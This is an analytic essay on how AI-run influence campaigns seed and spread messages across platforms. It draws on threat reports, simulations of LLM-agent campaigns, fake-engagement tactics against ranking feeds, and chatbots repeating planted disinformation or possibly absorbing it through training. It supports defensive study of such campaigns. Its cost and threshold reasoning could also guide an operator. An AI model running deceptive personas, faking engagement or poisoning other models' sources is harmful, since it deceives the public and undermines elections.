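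Matching links also don't show that people carried a message from one platform to another. Suppose that a Telegram channel and an X account both post the same 12 obscure articles. One operator may run both, in which case the campaign has used two seeds and no reader has carried the message across. A reader of the channel may have copied the links to X, giving one seed a second audience. Or the owners of both accounts may read the same website and have no connection with each other. The pattern of links would be identical in all three cases. The link comparison ignores the order of posting, which could rule out some explanations, but either an operator or a reader could post the links on X a day after they appeared on Telegram.

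The wording search shows how easily such methods flag innocent activity. All 16 Facebook accounts it identified belonged to The Young Turks, a left-leaning American media network whose pages naturally publish the same material.

A defender who mistakes an operator's accounts for members of the audience will underestimate how many seeds the campaign needs. Suppose that 1,000 people who use both platforms see a story on Telegram and that 100 accounts then post it on X. The crossing probability appears to be 10%. If the operator runs 60 of those accounts, only 40 members of the audience have carried the story and the true probability is 4%. With R at 0.8 and half the audience shared, the campaign needs 18,400 seeds to reach 100,000 people, not the 16,000 the defender expected. The defender has also failed to count the operator's 60 accounts as seeds.

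A message is sometimes easier to trace within a single platform. A forwarded Telegram message shows the channel it came from, and *Cross-Platform Production Signatures of State-Linked Information Operations* (2026) uses these records to identify channels that draw on the same sources. A link copied from Telegram to X has no such label. Timing is a poor substitute, because the same study found that groups of channels advertising cryptocurrency or exchanging promotions also posted in step, so synchronised posting is no more typical of political groups than of these groups.

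A defender could estimate q more closely by sending her own message. An election authority, for example, might announce a polling date on Telegram, Facebook and X, using a different link on each, and count how often people post the Telegram link on X. It would know which accounts were seeds, but would still need a survey to estimate how many people with accounts on both platforms had seen the announcement. People may also be much quicker to carry a scandal to their other accounts than a polling date.

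## What counts as a seed in an AI-run campaign

Premise 3, that seeds are existing users, fits a firm that hands out free samples, because its customers already have friends who listen to them. A new TikTok account has no such audience, and in the model a seed with no contacts activates nobody else.

Even a fake account with as many attentive followers as an ordinary user is worth less than that user. Suppose each person reached passes the message to m others on average, with m below 1. By the earlier formula, an ordinary user who serves as a seed reaches 1/(1 − m) people, counting herself. The fake account isn't a member of the audience, so it reaches one person fewer:

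1/(1 − m) − 1 = m/(1 − m)

When m is 0.8, the user reaches five people and the account reaches four. When m is 0.2, the user reaches 1.25 and the account reaches 0.25, so the operator needs five accounts to match one persuaded user. An account with a tenth as many followers reaches a tenth as many people.

### Five kinds of seed

A campaign can start a message from at least five kinds of source, which differ in ways that matter for a seeding budget. The entries below describe typical cases.

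| Kind of seed | Audience at the start | Main cost | Lifetime | Does one identity span platforms? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuaded user | Her existing contacts | Winning her over | While she stays convinced | Yes, if she uses several |
| Paid influencer | Often large | A fee | As long as the deal lasts | Often |
| Bought or new account | Few real followers, or none | A price per account, including those that never work | Until it fails or the platform removes it | Seldom |
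| Long-lived persona | None at first | Months of posting to gain followers | Months or years | Yes, by design |
| Planted article or video | The outlet's audience | Writing and pitching, sometimes a payment | As long as the outlet keeps it online | People can link to it anywhere |

Persuaded users and paid influencers come closest to premise 3, and they need not know who is behind the campaign. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes an operation that used invented personas of Americans and Chinese immigrants to encourage an influencer's content criticising the United States. If the encouragement worked, the influencer was the seed, and the personas were part of the effort to win the influencer over. A defender who counted each persona as a seed would overestimate the campaign's seeds.

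The greedy method can choose badly when influencers charge different prices. Suppose an operator has $1,000. A student would post the message for $10 and reach 20 people, while an influencer would charge $1,000 and reach 1,000. A planner who goes by reach per dollar picks the student first and can then no longer afford the influencer, so the campaign reaches 20 people instead of 1,000. The planner can avoid this by comparing the greedy choice with the best single seed the budget would buy. Operations such as Russia's Storm-1516, which has used influencers, face this kind of choice.

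In the multiplex model of Kuhnle and colleagues, a person who uses four platforms is one seed, so a persona with an account on each of four platforms is also one seed. The cluster of 120 accounts in the earlier example could be 120 seeds, or only 30 if each persona has four accounts. A defender who compares the accounts she finds with the number of seeds the model predicts has to count both in the same unit.

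An operator can make a persona post on every platform, so premise 2 holds for personas even if ordinary users rarely carry messages between platforms. But using one identity on several platforms adds no reach under the any-platform rule, because four unconnected accounts with the same followers would reach the same people. A shared identity could reduce the campaign's effect if people count sources, since someone who recognises the persona on two platforms has heard from only one. A matching profile elsewhere may reassure a reader who checks whether an account is genuine, but the model doesn't include that benefit.

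### What AI swarms are expected to change

Schroeder and colleagues (preprint 2025, final version 2026) define a malicious AI swarm as a group of agents that keep lasting identities, coordinate while varying their content, adapt in real time, work on several platforms and need little human oversight. Together these capabilities could turn cheap new accounts into long-lived personas. If agents can reliably win followers in the communities they enter, an operator can start with accounts that have no audience, and the main drawback is the time it takes to build one.

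The paper separates documented trends from projections. The documented trends include language models shifting firmly held beliefs in laboratory settings and deepfakes appearing in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. In the Russian Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter operation, which used older methods, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues attribute part of this weakness to the cost and slowness of human operators, which they expect AI to reduce.

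Most of their claims about the swarms themselves are projections. For example, a swarm could test millions of small variations in wording, or create the impression that people on both sides of a political divide agree. They present the resulting harms to democracy as conditional, and say that growing scepticism about unverified content and a move towards smaller communities, among other developments, might limit them.

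In one projection, new personas become less useful as seeds. Many operators can afford cheap accounts, and if AI-written posts fill people's feeds, both users and ranking algorithms may fall back on follower counts, verification badges and existing fame. Influencers would then become more valuable as seeds and unknown accounts less so.

### Agent-run accounts so far

The New York Times investigation of September 2026 documents at least two of the five capabilities, namely operating with little human oversight and working on several platforms. According to The Jerusalem Post, US intelligence agencies and cybersecurity experts traced agent-run campaigns to state-backed groups in China and Iran and to two private Israeli firms. US officials told the newspaper that this was one of the first times that agents built on Chinese models had handled every stage of a campaign, from opening accounts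 to coordinating messages. In an August 2026 report, Meta described AI as part of automated systems that produce, adapt and distribute content with little human involvement.

Maor Sellek, co-founder of IntelEye, one of the Israeli firms, told the newspaper that it had bought 10,000 accounts and handed them to AI agents, but that only about 1,000 were operational. The agents commented on posts to boost engagement, and Sellek said they were not very successful. The investigation found that they published material both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu before the Israeli elections. IntelEye denies running influence campaigns and calls the project defensive research. That defence gives it a reason to play down its results, so its claim of little success is weaker evidence than an outside measurement would be.

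If the figures are right, IntelEye bought ten accounts for every one that worked, so each working seed cost ten times the price of an account, excluding running costs. If another operator bought 10,000 accounts with the same success rate, a defender who counted every account as a seed would overestimate the number of seeds tenfold.

An account without followers can reach people by commenting. Readers of a popular post may see the comments beneath it, so a comment in effect creates temporary links from the account to those readers. The basic model leaves out these links. In the cases OpenAI has examined, however, the comments drew little response. One operation posted replies on X to associates of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. OpenAI found that most of its accounts had no followers and received no replies. In another case, on Facebook and TikTok, OpenAI found no comment with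 more than single-digit replies, likes or shares, and most had none. Some people may have read the comments without reacting, so these counts do not measure how many people saw them.

OpenAI put the Facebook and TikTok operation in Category 2 of the Breakout Scale, which rates the impact of influence operations from 1 to 6. Category 2 means activity on several platforms with little sign that real people picked it up.

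An operation that OpenAI exposed in August 2026 shows that being on many platforms does not by itself bring an audience. It promoted a supposed research institute, the International Burke Institute, on X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram. Some accounts used the institute's name, while others posed as ordinary users and mostly posted its articles. The operation also put copied academic work on the institute's website to make it look credible. OpenAI checked 36 of the articles, and 34 were copies.

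The operators registered the website in February 2025, but when OpenAI published its findings a year and a half later, the institute's official accounts still had few subscribers and their posts typically drew few views. The operation's Telegram channels aimed at particular countries did better, generally with 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. Follower counts can include fake accounts, and OpenAI rated the whole operation at the lower end of Category 3, meaning there were some signs that it reached real audiences. Even so, the channels were closer to the model's seeds than the institute's accounts were, because they had followers to send messages to.

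An audience takes time to build, so how quickly platforms remove accounts matters as much as the price of the accounts. Suppose each persona gains ten real followers a week and the platform removes 5% of the remaining personas each week. After 20 weeks, a surviving persona has 200 followers and 36% of the personas survive, an average of about 72 followers for each persona the operator started. After 50 weeks, a survivor has 500 followers, but only 8% of the personas are left and the average has fallen to about 38. If the platform removed 10% a week instead, the average would never rise above about 35. In this example, doubling the removal rate roughly halves the largest audience the operator can expect from a given number of personas.

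An operation can survive the loss of its accounts. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian operation that was trying to use OpenAI's models again, a year after OpenAI had reported on it. OpenAI thought the activity was consistent with the work of a marketing company. Commercial operators may also keep personas between jobs. Anthropic reported in 2025 on a service that ran personas for several clients. Such a service could spread the cost of building an audience over many campaigns, so a client might pay much less than it would to build the same personas from scratch.

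### Stories that other people publish

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, covers a Russian and an Iranian operation that used other people's audiences. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish long articles about the US-Iran conflict and write pitches to editors. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that nearly 100 articles appeared in about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. One outlet had almost 2 million Facebook followers.

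The same operators also produced batches of social media comments in English and Persian, which drew few likes, views or replies. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI put the articles in Category 4 and the comments in Category 2. This comparison is unusually useful because the same operators made both with the same AI tool. But a long article takes more work than a comment, so the ratings do not show which achieved more for the effort.

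Publication did not always mean that an editor had accepted the work. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that one invented author posted in the community section of Daily Kos, a progressive US website, where anyone can publish without review. Posting there is closer to opening an account than to placing an article. The UK-based Middle East Monitor, by contrast, published at least 21 articles by four of the invented authors and later took down their author pages.

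The Russian operation targeted Latin America, mostly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. It appears to have controlled a research centre through an invented person, and the centre employed local people who seem not to have known they were working for Russians. In the model's terms, these employees were existing users whom the operation recruited by deception. Their research was largely their own work, with little use of AI. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to their superiors.

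One of those reports described an email to schools in Peru, faked to look as if it came from a regional education authority. It told the schools to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whom many Poles revile because his movement killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one event took place. A Polish news report followed, prompting a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament to suggest barring Bandera's admirers from entering Poland. OpenAI rated the operation Category 5, the highest rating it has given. The story began with an email address, so a defender looking for the social media accounts that started it might have found none.

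OpenAI also found that the operators took credit for events they had not caused, and it cautions against accepting their claims of impact. NPR reports that OpenAI considered this its widest-reaching case because a politician had responded in public. The rating reflects who reacted, so it cannot be converted into a number of people reached, which limits its use for estimating seeds.

The same pattern appears in other cases. OpenAI gave a Category 4 rating to a Chinese operation that had placed long articles critical of the United States in Latin American media, possibly by paying for some of them. Its social media accounts had few followers and little engagement. Bot Mutiny reports that, across 30 operations OpenAI exposed in two and a half years, those that got material into real media tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts. OpenAI mostly sees operations that use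 its own models and that its investigators catch, and it could not measure how many people read the Latin American articles. Even so, the pattern is consistent enough that a defender should not treat the number of fake accounts as a measure of how far a campaign could spread.

### Simulated campaigns

Because investigators see only parts of real operations, some researchers simulate whole campaigns with AI agents playing both the operators and the audience. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) put ten campaign agents and 40 ordinary agents on an imitation of X. The campaign agents had to promote a political candidate and a hashtag. The researchers based the ordinary agents on real Twitter users from the 2020 US election. Half of these agents were sympathetic to the campaign and half were opposed.

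The researchers varied how much the campaign agents knew. Some groups had only a common goal, some also knew who their teammates were, and some met every five rounds to review their results and agree on tactics. Each version ran three times for 50 rounds.

| | Common goal only | Teammates known | Joint planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of campaign agents' re-shares that went to teammates | 82% | 96% | 94% |
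| Re-shares by ordinary agents, per campaign post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
| Comments by ordinary agents, per campaign post | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Average size of a cascade, in posts | 3.84 | 4.26 | 4.56 |

When the agents were told who their teammates were, re-shares by ordinary agents rose by 36%, although the number of seeds stayed the same. In the independent cascade model, seeds never make each other more effective. If real agents gain followers or credibility by supporting one another, an extra agent could add more to a large group than to a small one. Returns would then increase, and the 63% guarantee would fail. Three runs per version are too few to establish this, and the extra re-shares did not come from a broader range of ordinary agents.

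Cascade size is also a poor measure of reach. It counts every post in a cascade, including those by the campaign's own agents, whose re-shares were mostly of each other's posts. Ordinary agents contributed only about 1.1 to 1.5 re-shares and comments per campaign post.

The campaign agents' posts were much more alike than those of ordinary agents, with an average similarity score of about 0.9 compared with 0.6. Some of this similarity is unsurprising because the campaign agents all promoted one candidate. But it suggests that agents with a shared goal do not automatically produce the varied wording that Schroeder and colleagues expect from swarms.

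The simulation had one campaign agent for every four ordinary ones, so it resembles a small forum more than a country. A recommender system could also show the campaign agents' hashtag to ordinary agents who had never interacted with them.

*IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) simulated a larger population, with 10,000 ordinary agents, called civilians, and 1,000 campaign agents. Schroeder and Cha also worked on this study. The campaign has ten phases, including one in which its agents establish a presence on the platform before posting any campaign material, so the simulation at least represents new accounts' need for an audience. A manager agent gives the campaign agents private guidance and revises it as the campaign proceeds.

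For each set of conditions, the researchers compared 13 pairs of runs, one with the campaign and one without. On a belief scale from 0 to 10, the campaign raised trust in Russia by 0.130 points and support for eating insects by 0.132, and in separate runs it lowered trust in public institutions by 0.336. About 49% of the civilians, or roughly five for each campaign agent, had some interaction involving a campaign agent, whether or not they took up the message.

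The sizes of these changes depend on a rule that the researchers wrote. When a civilian sees relevant content, the simulation changes her belief by

persuasiveness × trust in the source × personal weight × repetition weight × update rate × direction × confidence

A language model scores the content for persuasiveness and direction, and gives a confidence level for that reading. The researchers set the update rate for each belief, and doubling it would roughly double the measured effect. The simulation can show what follows from these assumptions, such as which phase of a campaign produces most of the change in belief, but not how much a thousand agents would shift real opinion. Olejnik and colleagues say that their results do not estimate real-world persuasion. They ran the system with 100,000 civilians and 10,000 campaign agents, but only to show that it works at that scale.

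Both simulations provide better evidence about campaign agents than about audiences. A real operator could use the same language models, so defenders can learn something about what those models might do elsewhere from how they cooperate in a simulation. The simulated audiences were also language models, unlike any real audience. Both studies used a single simulated platform, so they provide no evidence about users shared between platforms.

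### Which seeds fit the model

Persuaded users and paid influencers fit premise 3 once the model allows seeds to have different prices. They already have contacts, and the operator can choose them for their position in the network. For these seeds, the seeding budgets in the multiplex studies have a clear meaning, although the other premises may still not hold.

A bought or new account with no followers does not fit the model. Treating it as an ordinary user gives it an audience it has not yet earned, and so underestimates how many accounts the operator needs. A persona with an established following fits better, but the campaign created its links, and a planner cannot know in advance whose attention it will win. A defender could reasonably enter such an account into the model with the real followers it has today, but would have to allow for the possibility that it may gain more or that the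 platform may remove it before the campaign starts.

Planted articles fit the idea of a seed least well. An article has readers but no place in the network of users, which makes it more like the billboards in the model of Ali and colleagues. The people who read it and post it are better candidates for seeds. Suppose 10,000 people read a planted article and 1% of them post it on whichever platforms they use. The operator gains 100 persuaded users, who together reach 500 people when m is 0.8. To reach as many with fake accounts that each have a tenth of an ordinary user's following, the operator would need 1,250 accounts. A defender searching for coordinated accounts would find only 100 real people with no connection to the operator.

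## Spread through feeds, search engines and chatbots

Under premise 4, a message moves only along links between users. That is roughly true where people see only what the accounts they follow have posted or shared, but many platforms now also add posts from strangers to people's feeds. A ranking program estimates how likely each user is to watch, like or share each of many candidate posts, and shows her those with the highest scores. A new post has no record of responses, so its first viewers' reactions strongly affect how many more people see it.

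A platform might show a video from an account with 20 followers to 500 people who have watched similar videos. If enough of them watch to the end, it shows the video to 5,000 more people, and then perhaps to 50,000. Nobody in that audience has to follow the account or anyone who shared the video. In the independent cascade model, the account could reach other people only through its 20 followers.

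Researchers outside the platforms can see little of this process. *Modeling information diffusion in social media* (Iamnitchi, Hall and colleagues, 2023) describes work for a US military research programme on simulating online discussion. It lists the opaque effects of platforms' algorithms among the obstacles to modelling how information spreads.

### How far posts spread

Posts seldom spread far from person to person, even where follower links carry most of them. In *The Structure of Online Diffusion Networks*, Goel, Watts and Goldstein (2012) traced adoption in seven online settings, including news stories on Twitter, a Facebook app and a paid telephone service. In every setting, at least 73% of cascades never got beyond the first adopter, or seed, and cascades averaged between 1.1 and 1.4 people. Seeds and their direct contacts made up 94% to 99% of all adopters. Large cascades were too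 rare and too small to change this pattern. In two of the four largest cascades, nearly everyone had got the item directly from one user with a very large following.

Large cascades are so rare that studying them takes an enormous sample. Goel, Anderson and colleagues (2016), in *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion*, collected about a billion cascades from a year of Twitter posts linking to news, videos, images and petitions. The average cascade contained 1.3 posts, including the first. About one in 4,000 reached 100 posts, and about one in 100,000 reached 1,000.

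They measured the shape of the large cascades with a quantity they call structural virality, the average number of steps between two posts in the same cascade. If a cascade has n posts and d<sub>ij</sub> is the number of steps between posts i and j, its structural virality is

Σ d<sub>ij</sub> / (n(n − 1))

where the sum covers every ordered pair of posts. If 99 people all repost directly from one account, the result is 1.98. If the same 100 posts form a single chain, it is about 34. For images and videos, the median stayed below 3 even in cascades of 10,000 posts or more. Petitions, at between 7 and 8, spread through more steps. Size and structural virality had a correlation of only 0.2 for news and almost none for images and videos. The researchers concluded that popularity depends mostly on the largest single broadcast, meaning the number of people who repost directly from one account.

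By the earlier formula for reach per seed, an average of 1.3 posts per cascade means that each person passes a message on to about 0.23 others. That is close to the 0.2 in an earlier example, where shared users who always carried messages between platforms reduced the number of seeds needed by only an eighth. However, the average covers every kind of link people posted, and a well-made false story might spread much further. It also excludes people who read a post without reposting it.

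AI lowers the cost of each post a campaign makes. Because large cascades are rare, the number of posts may matter more than the number of accounts. If each post had an independent one-in-4,000 chance of starting a cascade of 100 posts, a campaign that made 4,000 posts would have a 63% chance of starting at least one, whether it used ten accounts or a thousand.

These studies don't refute premise 4, because a follower network in which a few people have huge audiences can produce large broadcasts too. Goel, Anderson and colleagues simulated such a network, with each person passing a message to only 0.5 others on average. The simulation roughly matched the frequency of large cascades and their average structural virality, though not the full variety of their shapes.

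However, their method could not have detected spread through a recommended feed. They treated a user as the start of a new cascade if nobody she followed had posted the item before her. If 1,000 strangers saw a video in their feeds and ten reposted it, the method would record ten new seeds and no spread.

### Views on recommendation-led platforms

Recent figures from platforms with recommended feeds mostly count views and do not show how viewers reached a post. In 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, identified 73 TikTok accounts that had used AI to make thousands of fakes attacking the British prime minister and government. These drew millions of views, or tens of thousands per account on average. NewsGuard found that the accounts were run to make money, so this was probably not an influence operation. However, an operator with political aims could use the same feed.

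Tens of thousands of views per account is far more than the cascade studies would suggest for a typical seed, but the two measures are not comparable, because someone who watches a few seconds of a video has not become active in the model's sense. In a simulation in *Quantifying the vulnerabilities of the online public square to adversarial manipulation tactics* (Truong, Lou and colleagues, 2024), about ten times as many accounts saw a message as reshared it. To test premise 4 on TikTok, a researcher would need to know what share of a video's viewers followed the account or someone who had shared the video. TikTok could work this out from its own records, but a researcher with only the total view count could not.

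### False engagement

Ranking programs use likes, comments and shares as evidence of interest, so an operator can try to fake that interest. Schroeder and colleagues describe how older networks of coordinated accounts inflated engagement to make algorithms show their posts to more people. *Detecting FIMI* (2026), a study of tools for detecting foreign information manipulation, describes automated accounts that similarly hijack trending topics. Accounts used this way need no followers, because they are meant to influence the ranking program.

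The value of a fake account depends on how many others there are. A platform might show a post to 20,000 people if it receives 50 reactions in its first hour, and to hardly anyone otherwise. Without genuine reactions, 49 fake accounts would add almost no viewers, and the 50th would add about 20,000. This violates diminishing returns, as fixed personal thresholds do, but here the platform sets the threshold. Accounts beyond the 50th add nothing. The average of 400 viewers per account would therefore mislead a defender, because removing any one of the 50 accounts within the hour would prevent the recommendation.

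Reactions on one platform normally don't affect a post's ranking on another. If two platforms both used this rule, 80 accounts split equally between them would fail on both, even if the two audiences were identical. In the multiplex model, shared users let seeds on different platforms support one another, but those users can't combine the platforms' separate counts.

*Manipulating the Online Marketplace of Ideas* (Lou, Flammini and Menczer, 2019) reports a pattern on Twitter that fits rising returns. Among articles from unreliable sources, human posts grew more than proportionally with posts by likely bots. If the exponent were 1.2, for example, an article with twice as many bot posts would have about 2.3 times as many human posts. Fact-checking articles showed no such pattern. But the bots may have chosen articles that were already spreading quickly among people, and the comparison cannot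 show which came first.

It can also be hard to tell false engagement from real enthusiasm. IBTimes UK's *MAGA X Accounts Accused of 'Manufacturing' James Talarico's Hospital Scandal* (2026) reports an analysis of a false claim about a Democratic candidate for the US Senate in Texas. The analysis found 605 copied or nearly identical posts on X that helped spread the claim, but no independent proof of coordination. The posts might have come from hundreds of separate supporters who copied one another, or from a much smaller group. False engagement also doesn't always work, if IntelEye's co-founder was right about its agents' poor results.

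### Simulating a manipulated feed

Truong and colleagues simulated what happens to people's feeds when fake accounts enter a community. They took a network of 10,006 real Twitter users, who each followed about 180 others on average, and added 5% as many fake accounts. Each feed held the 15 most recent messages from the accounts a user followed. At each step, a user either posted something new or reshared a message from her feed. The probability of resharing a given message was proportional to its appeal × its engagement × its recency. Messages from fake accounts had a quality of zero.

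The researchers compared the average quality of the messages in real users' feeds with the average when there were no fake accounts:

| Tactic | Strongest version tested | Remaining quality |
|---|---|---|
| Infiltration | Each user has a 10% chance of following each fake account | Less than 50% |
| Flooding | Fake accounts share each message 64 times, with 1% infiltration | Less than 70% |
| Deception | Every fake message has the greatest possible appeal, with 1% infiltration | About 70% |
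| Infiltration with flooding, or with deception | As above, with 10% infiltration | 40% |
| All three | As above, with 10% infiltration | 30% |

Infiltration did the most damage, but its strongest version, 10%, is extreme. With about 500 fake accounts, it means the average user follows 50 of them and each has about 1,000 real followers. Few of the accounts OpenAI has exposed came close to that. The separate tests of flooding and deception used 1% infiltration, so the average user followed only about five fake accounts. The table therefore does not compare the tactics at equal effort, and the losses in those two rows include whatever harm the 1% infiltration did alone.

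Flooding is a form of false engagement, and its returns can diminish under a ranking rule that weights posts in proportion to their engagement. In a feed of 15 messages that are equal in every respect, a user who reshares one picks any given message with probability 1/15, or about 7%. If one message has 32 times the engagement of the others, its chance rises to 32/46, or 70%. Doubling its engagement to 64 times raises the chance only to 82%. A proportional rule can therefore preserve diminishing returns where a cut-off destroys them, and an outsider usually doesn't know which kind of rule a platform uses.

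In a simulation by Truong and colleagues, fake accounts did less damage when they concentrated on users with many followers than when they gained followers at random. The popular users' feeds filled up with fake messages, which crowded one another out, while most other users saw few of them. This does not directly contradict influence maximisation, because the simulation measured the average quality of everybody's feed under a constant stream of messages, not the reach of a single message. In an earlier version of the simulation by Lou and colleagues, concentrating on popular users did slightly more harm than random targeting as long as infiltration was low.

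The simulation does not test premise 4, because its users see only messages from accounts they follow. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out search, personalisation and recommendations from outside a user's network, and that these could change the effect of each tactic.

### Answers without a network

Search engines and chatbots bring a claim to people who have no links to anyone spreading it. A person asks a question, and a program finds or composes an answer from published sources.

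A fake video also targeted James Talarico, the candidate in the hospital rumour, on 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas. In it, a man claiming to be a former student falsely accused Talarico of misconduct. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee* (2026) reports that the person whose name the video used says he is not the man in it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* (2026) reports that more than 850,000 people viewed the video in its first day, before X suspended the account that posted it. Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, and other researchers connected the video to Storm-1516.

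Almost 24 hours after the video appeared, Google's Gemini chatbot, the AI summaries in Google's search results and Microsoft's Copilot all repeated the false claim when asked whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. The sources cited in Google's summary did not mention such an accusation. The Council on Foreign Relations attributes the failure to a data void, a period in which little reliable information exists about a new claim. It says it is unclear whether Storm-1516 was trying to influence chatbots.

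This case is difficult for a defender who counts seeds, because one account had a larger audience in a day than most of the fake accounts described so far combined. Nobody has published how much of that audience came from followers, shares of the video or X's recommendations. The chatbot tests show that the false answer was available, but not how many voters asked the question.

Some researchers suspect that Russia is deliberately trying to shape what chatbots say. The Pravda network consists of nearly 300 websites posing as news outlets, according to Decode39's *Claude's propaganda blind spot* (2026). Schroeder and colleagues argue that these sites appear to be built for machines, because they duplicate articles across many domains, are awkward to use and have few human visitors. On this view, AI companies' programs collect the articles, and the next models learn false claims from them during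 training. In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that the ten leading AI tools had repeated false claims from the network in an audit.

Such an audit can't show that the network caused the answers, since the same claims usually circulate elsewhere. In *'Data Voids' Cause AI Models to Spread Russian Disinformation* (2024), Crovitz, NewsGuard's co-chief executive, had already offered another explanation, that sources of misinformation are often the only ones on a subject that AI models can reach. If so, a chatbot would repeat a claim because no reliable source had addressed it, and 300 copies of it might have little more effect than one.

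A later test fits this explanation better. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and NewsGuard took 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran and asked six chatbots two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. The chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time. They left the stories unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search results did, and cited state-linked media at largely similar rates. AI summaries in search engines did worse, and Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk the stories most of the time. NPR also cites Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, who found that AI tools make more errors where there are many questionable sources and few reliable ones.

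The Talarico answers are also more consistent with a data void than with contaminated training data. The video was less than a day old, so the chatbots almost certainly found the claim through web search, not in their training data.

The network could still affect AI models more slowly, through their training. NPR describes a study in which AI models gave more favourable answers about China's government and leaders when asked in Chinese than in English, apparently because the government controls so much of the Chinese-language media. But that effect came from a whole country's media over many years, and a few hundred little-read websites may not have a similar one. NPR's own test was in English, and the network might have more effect in languages with fewer reliable sources.

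### Adding the feed to the network

For some calculations, the network model can treat a feed as another node, with links from the accounts whose reactions it counts and links to a very large number of users. If each reaction has its own independent chance of triggering a recommendation, the feed behaves like a person in the independent cascade model, and diminishing returns still hold.

Diminishing returns can also survive a cut-off if the operator doesn't know where it lies. Suppose the cut-off is equally likely to be anywhere from 1 to 100 reactions, and that passing it brings 20,000 viewers. Each of the first 100 accounts then adds a 1% chance of success, worth 200 viewers on average. If the operator knows that the cut-off lies between 41 and 60, the first 40 accounts add nothing and each of the next 20 adds 1,000 viewers on average. The 63% guarantee then fails because returns increase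 at the 41st account.

Adding feeds to the multiplex also changes how shared users affect the spread of a story. If 1,000 of them see it on one platform and each has a 0.5% chance of posting it on another, there is a 99% chance that at least one will. A crossing probability that low makes little difference when stories spread through contacts, but when a feed spreads them, a single post may be enough, provided that the second platform's ranking program promotes it. The number of seeds needed then depends less on how many people carry the story than on how readily each feed promotes it.

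The extra node does not give a planner a stable set of links to work with. A person's followers change little from day to day, so a planner can use them to choose seeds in advance, but a feed's links depend on the content. A post about pensions and a post about football go to different people, and either might reach a different audience tomorrow, when it competes with other posts. A defender could use past posts to estimate how often a feed produces a large audience, but not to work out which seeds would reach particular voters with a new story.

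Chatbots fit even less well, because their links to users exist only when people ask, and the answer depends on what sources are available at that moment. In the basic models, an active node stays active, whereas a chatbot that repeats a claim one day may rebut it the next, after fact-checkers have published. A link can also disappear. After NPR showed Microsoft the questions that Bing's search summaries had got wrong, Bing stopped producing summaries for them.

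## Being reached and being persuaded

Premise 5 treats being active as the outcome a campaign wants. Published figures on a campaign's success may count people who saw a message, repeated it, talked about its subject, believed it or acted on it, for example by voting differently. These numbers can differ enormously. In 2016 the Internet Research Agency, an organisation closely linked to the Russian government, posted about the US election from accounts that impersonated Americans. According to *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023), Twitter counted 288 million views of the agency's posts over two and a half months, but only 1.4 million likes, retweets, replies and other direct interactions, or about one for every 200 views.

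Suppose that a million people see a false story about a candidate and 0.5% of them repeat it. That is close to the rate of interactions on Twitter, and probably generous, since someone who only likes a post hasn't repeated it. The other rates in this table are invented, and each row counts only people who also meet every condition above it:

| Outcome required | Share of the row above | People left |
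|---|---|---|
| Seeing the story | | 1,000,000 |
| Repeating it | 0.5% | 5,000 |
| Talking about its subject in their own words | 40% | 2,000 |
| Believing it | 50% | 1,000 |
| Voting differently because of it | 5% | 50 |

The same campaign could be said to reach a million people or 50, depending on which outcome we count. People don't have to pass through these outcomes in order. Most people who see a story say nothing about it, but some of them may believe it. If 2% of the 995,000 silent viewers believed it, that would add 19,900 believers, and if 5% of those believers voted differently, that would add 995 changed votes. A model that counts people who repeat a message can therefore miss most of the people who believe it and include many who pass it on without believing it.

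### Russian posts on Twitter in 2016

Eady and colleagues surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users in April 2016 and again just before the November election, and obtained a record of how they voted. They also searched the users' feeds for posts from accounts that Twitter had linked to foreign influence campaigns. About 63% had at least one Russian post in their feeds, which suggests that roughly 32 million people did nationwide.

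Most of those people had very few Russian posts in their feeds. 1% of the sample accounted for 70% of the posts, and 10% accounted for 98%. The published totals work out to more than 30,000 posts each for the 15 or so most exposed people over about eight months, and an average of about ten for the least exposed 90%. People who called themselves strong Republicans had about nine times as many as Democrats or independents, so a campaign to help Donald Trump was mostly reaching people who already favoured him. In the last month before the election, the average person's feed contained about four Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians.

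People mostly got the Russian posts through retweets by ordinary accounts they followed. By election day, retweets made up 75% to 80% of exposures. The posts travelled along links between users, at least on their last step, so premise 4 held reasonably well for this campaign.

Premise 5 did not hold. Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between the number of Russian posts in a person's feed and changes in their positions on eight policy issues, in how far apart they thought the candidates were, or in their vote. They also checked whether people who had preferred Hillary Clinton switched to a third party or stayed at home. Their estimated effect on voting for Trump was a fall of 0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from a fall of 1.15 to a rise of 0.78.

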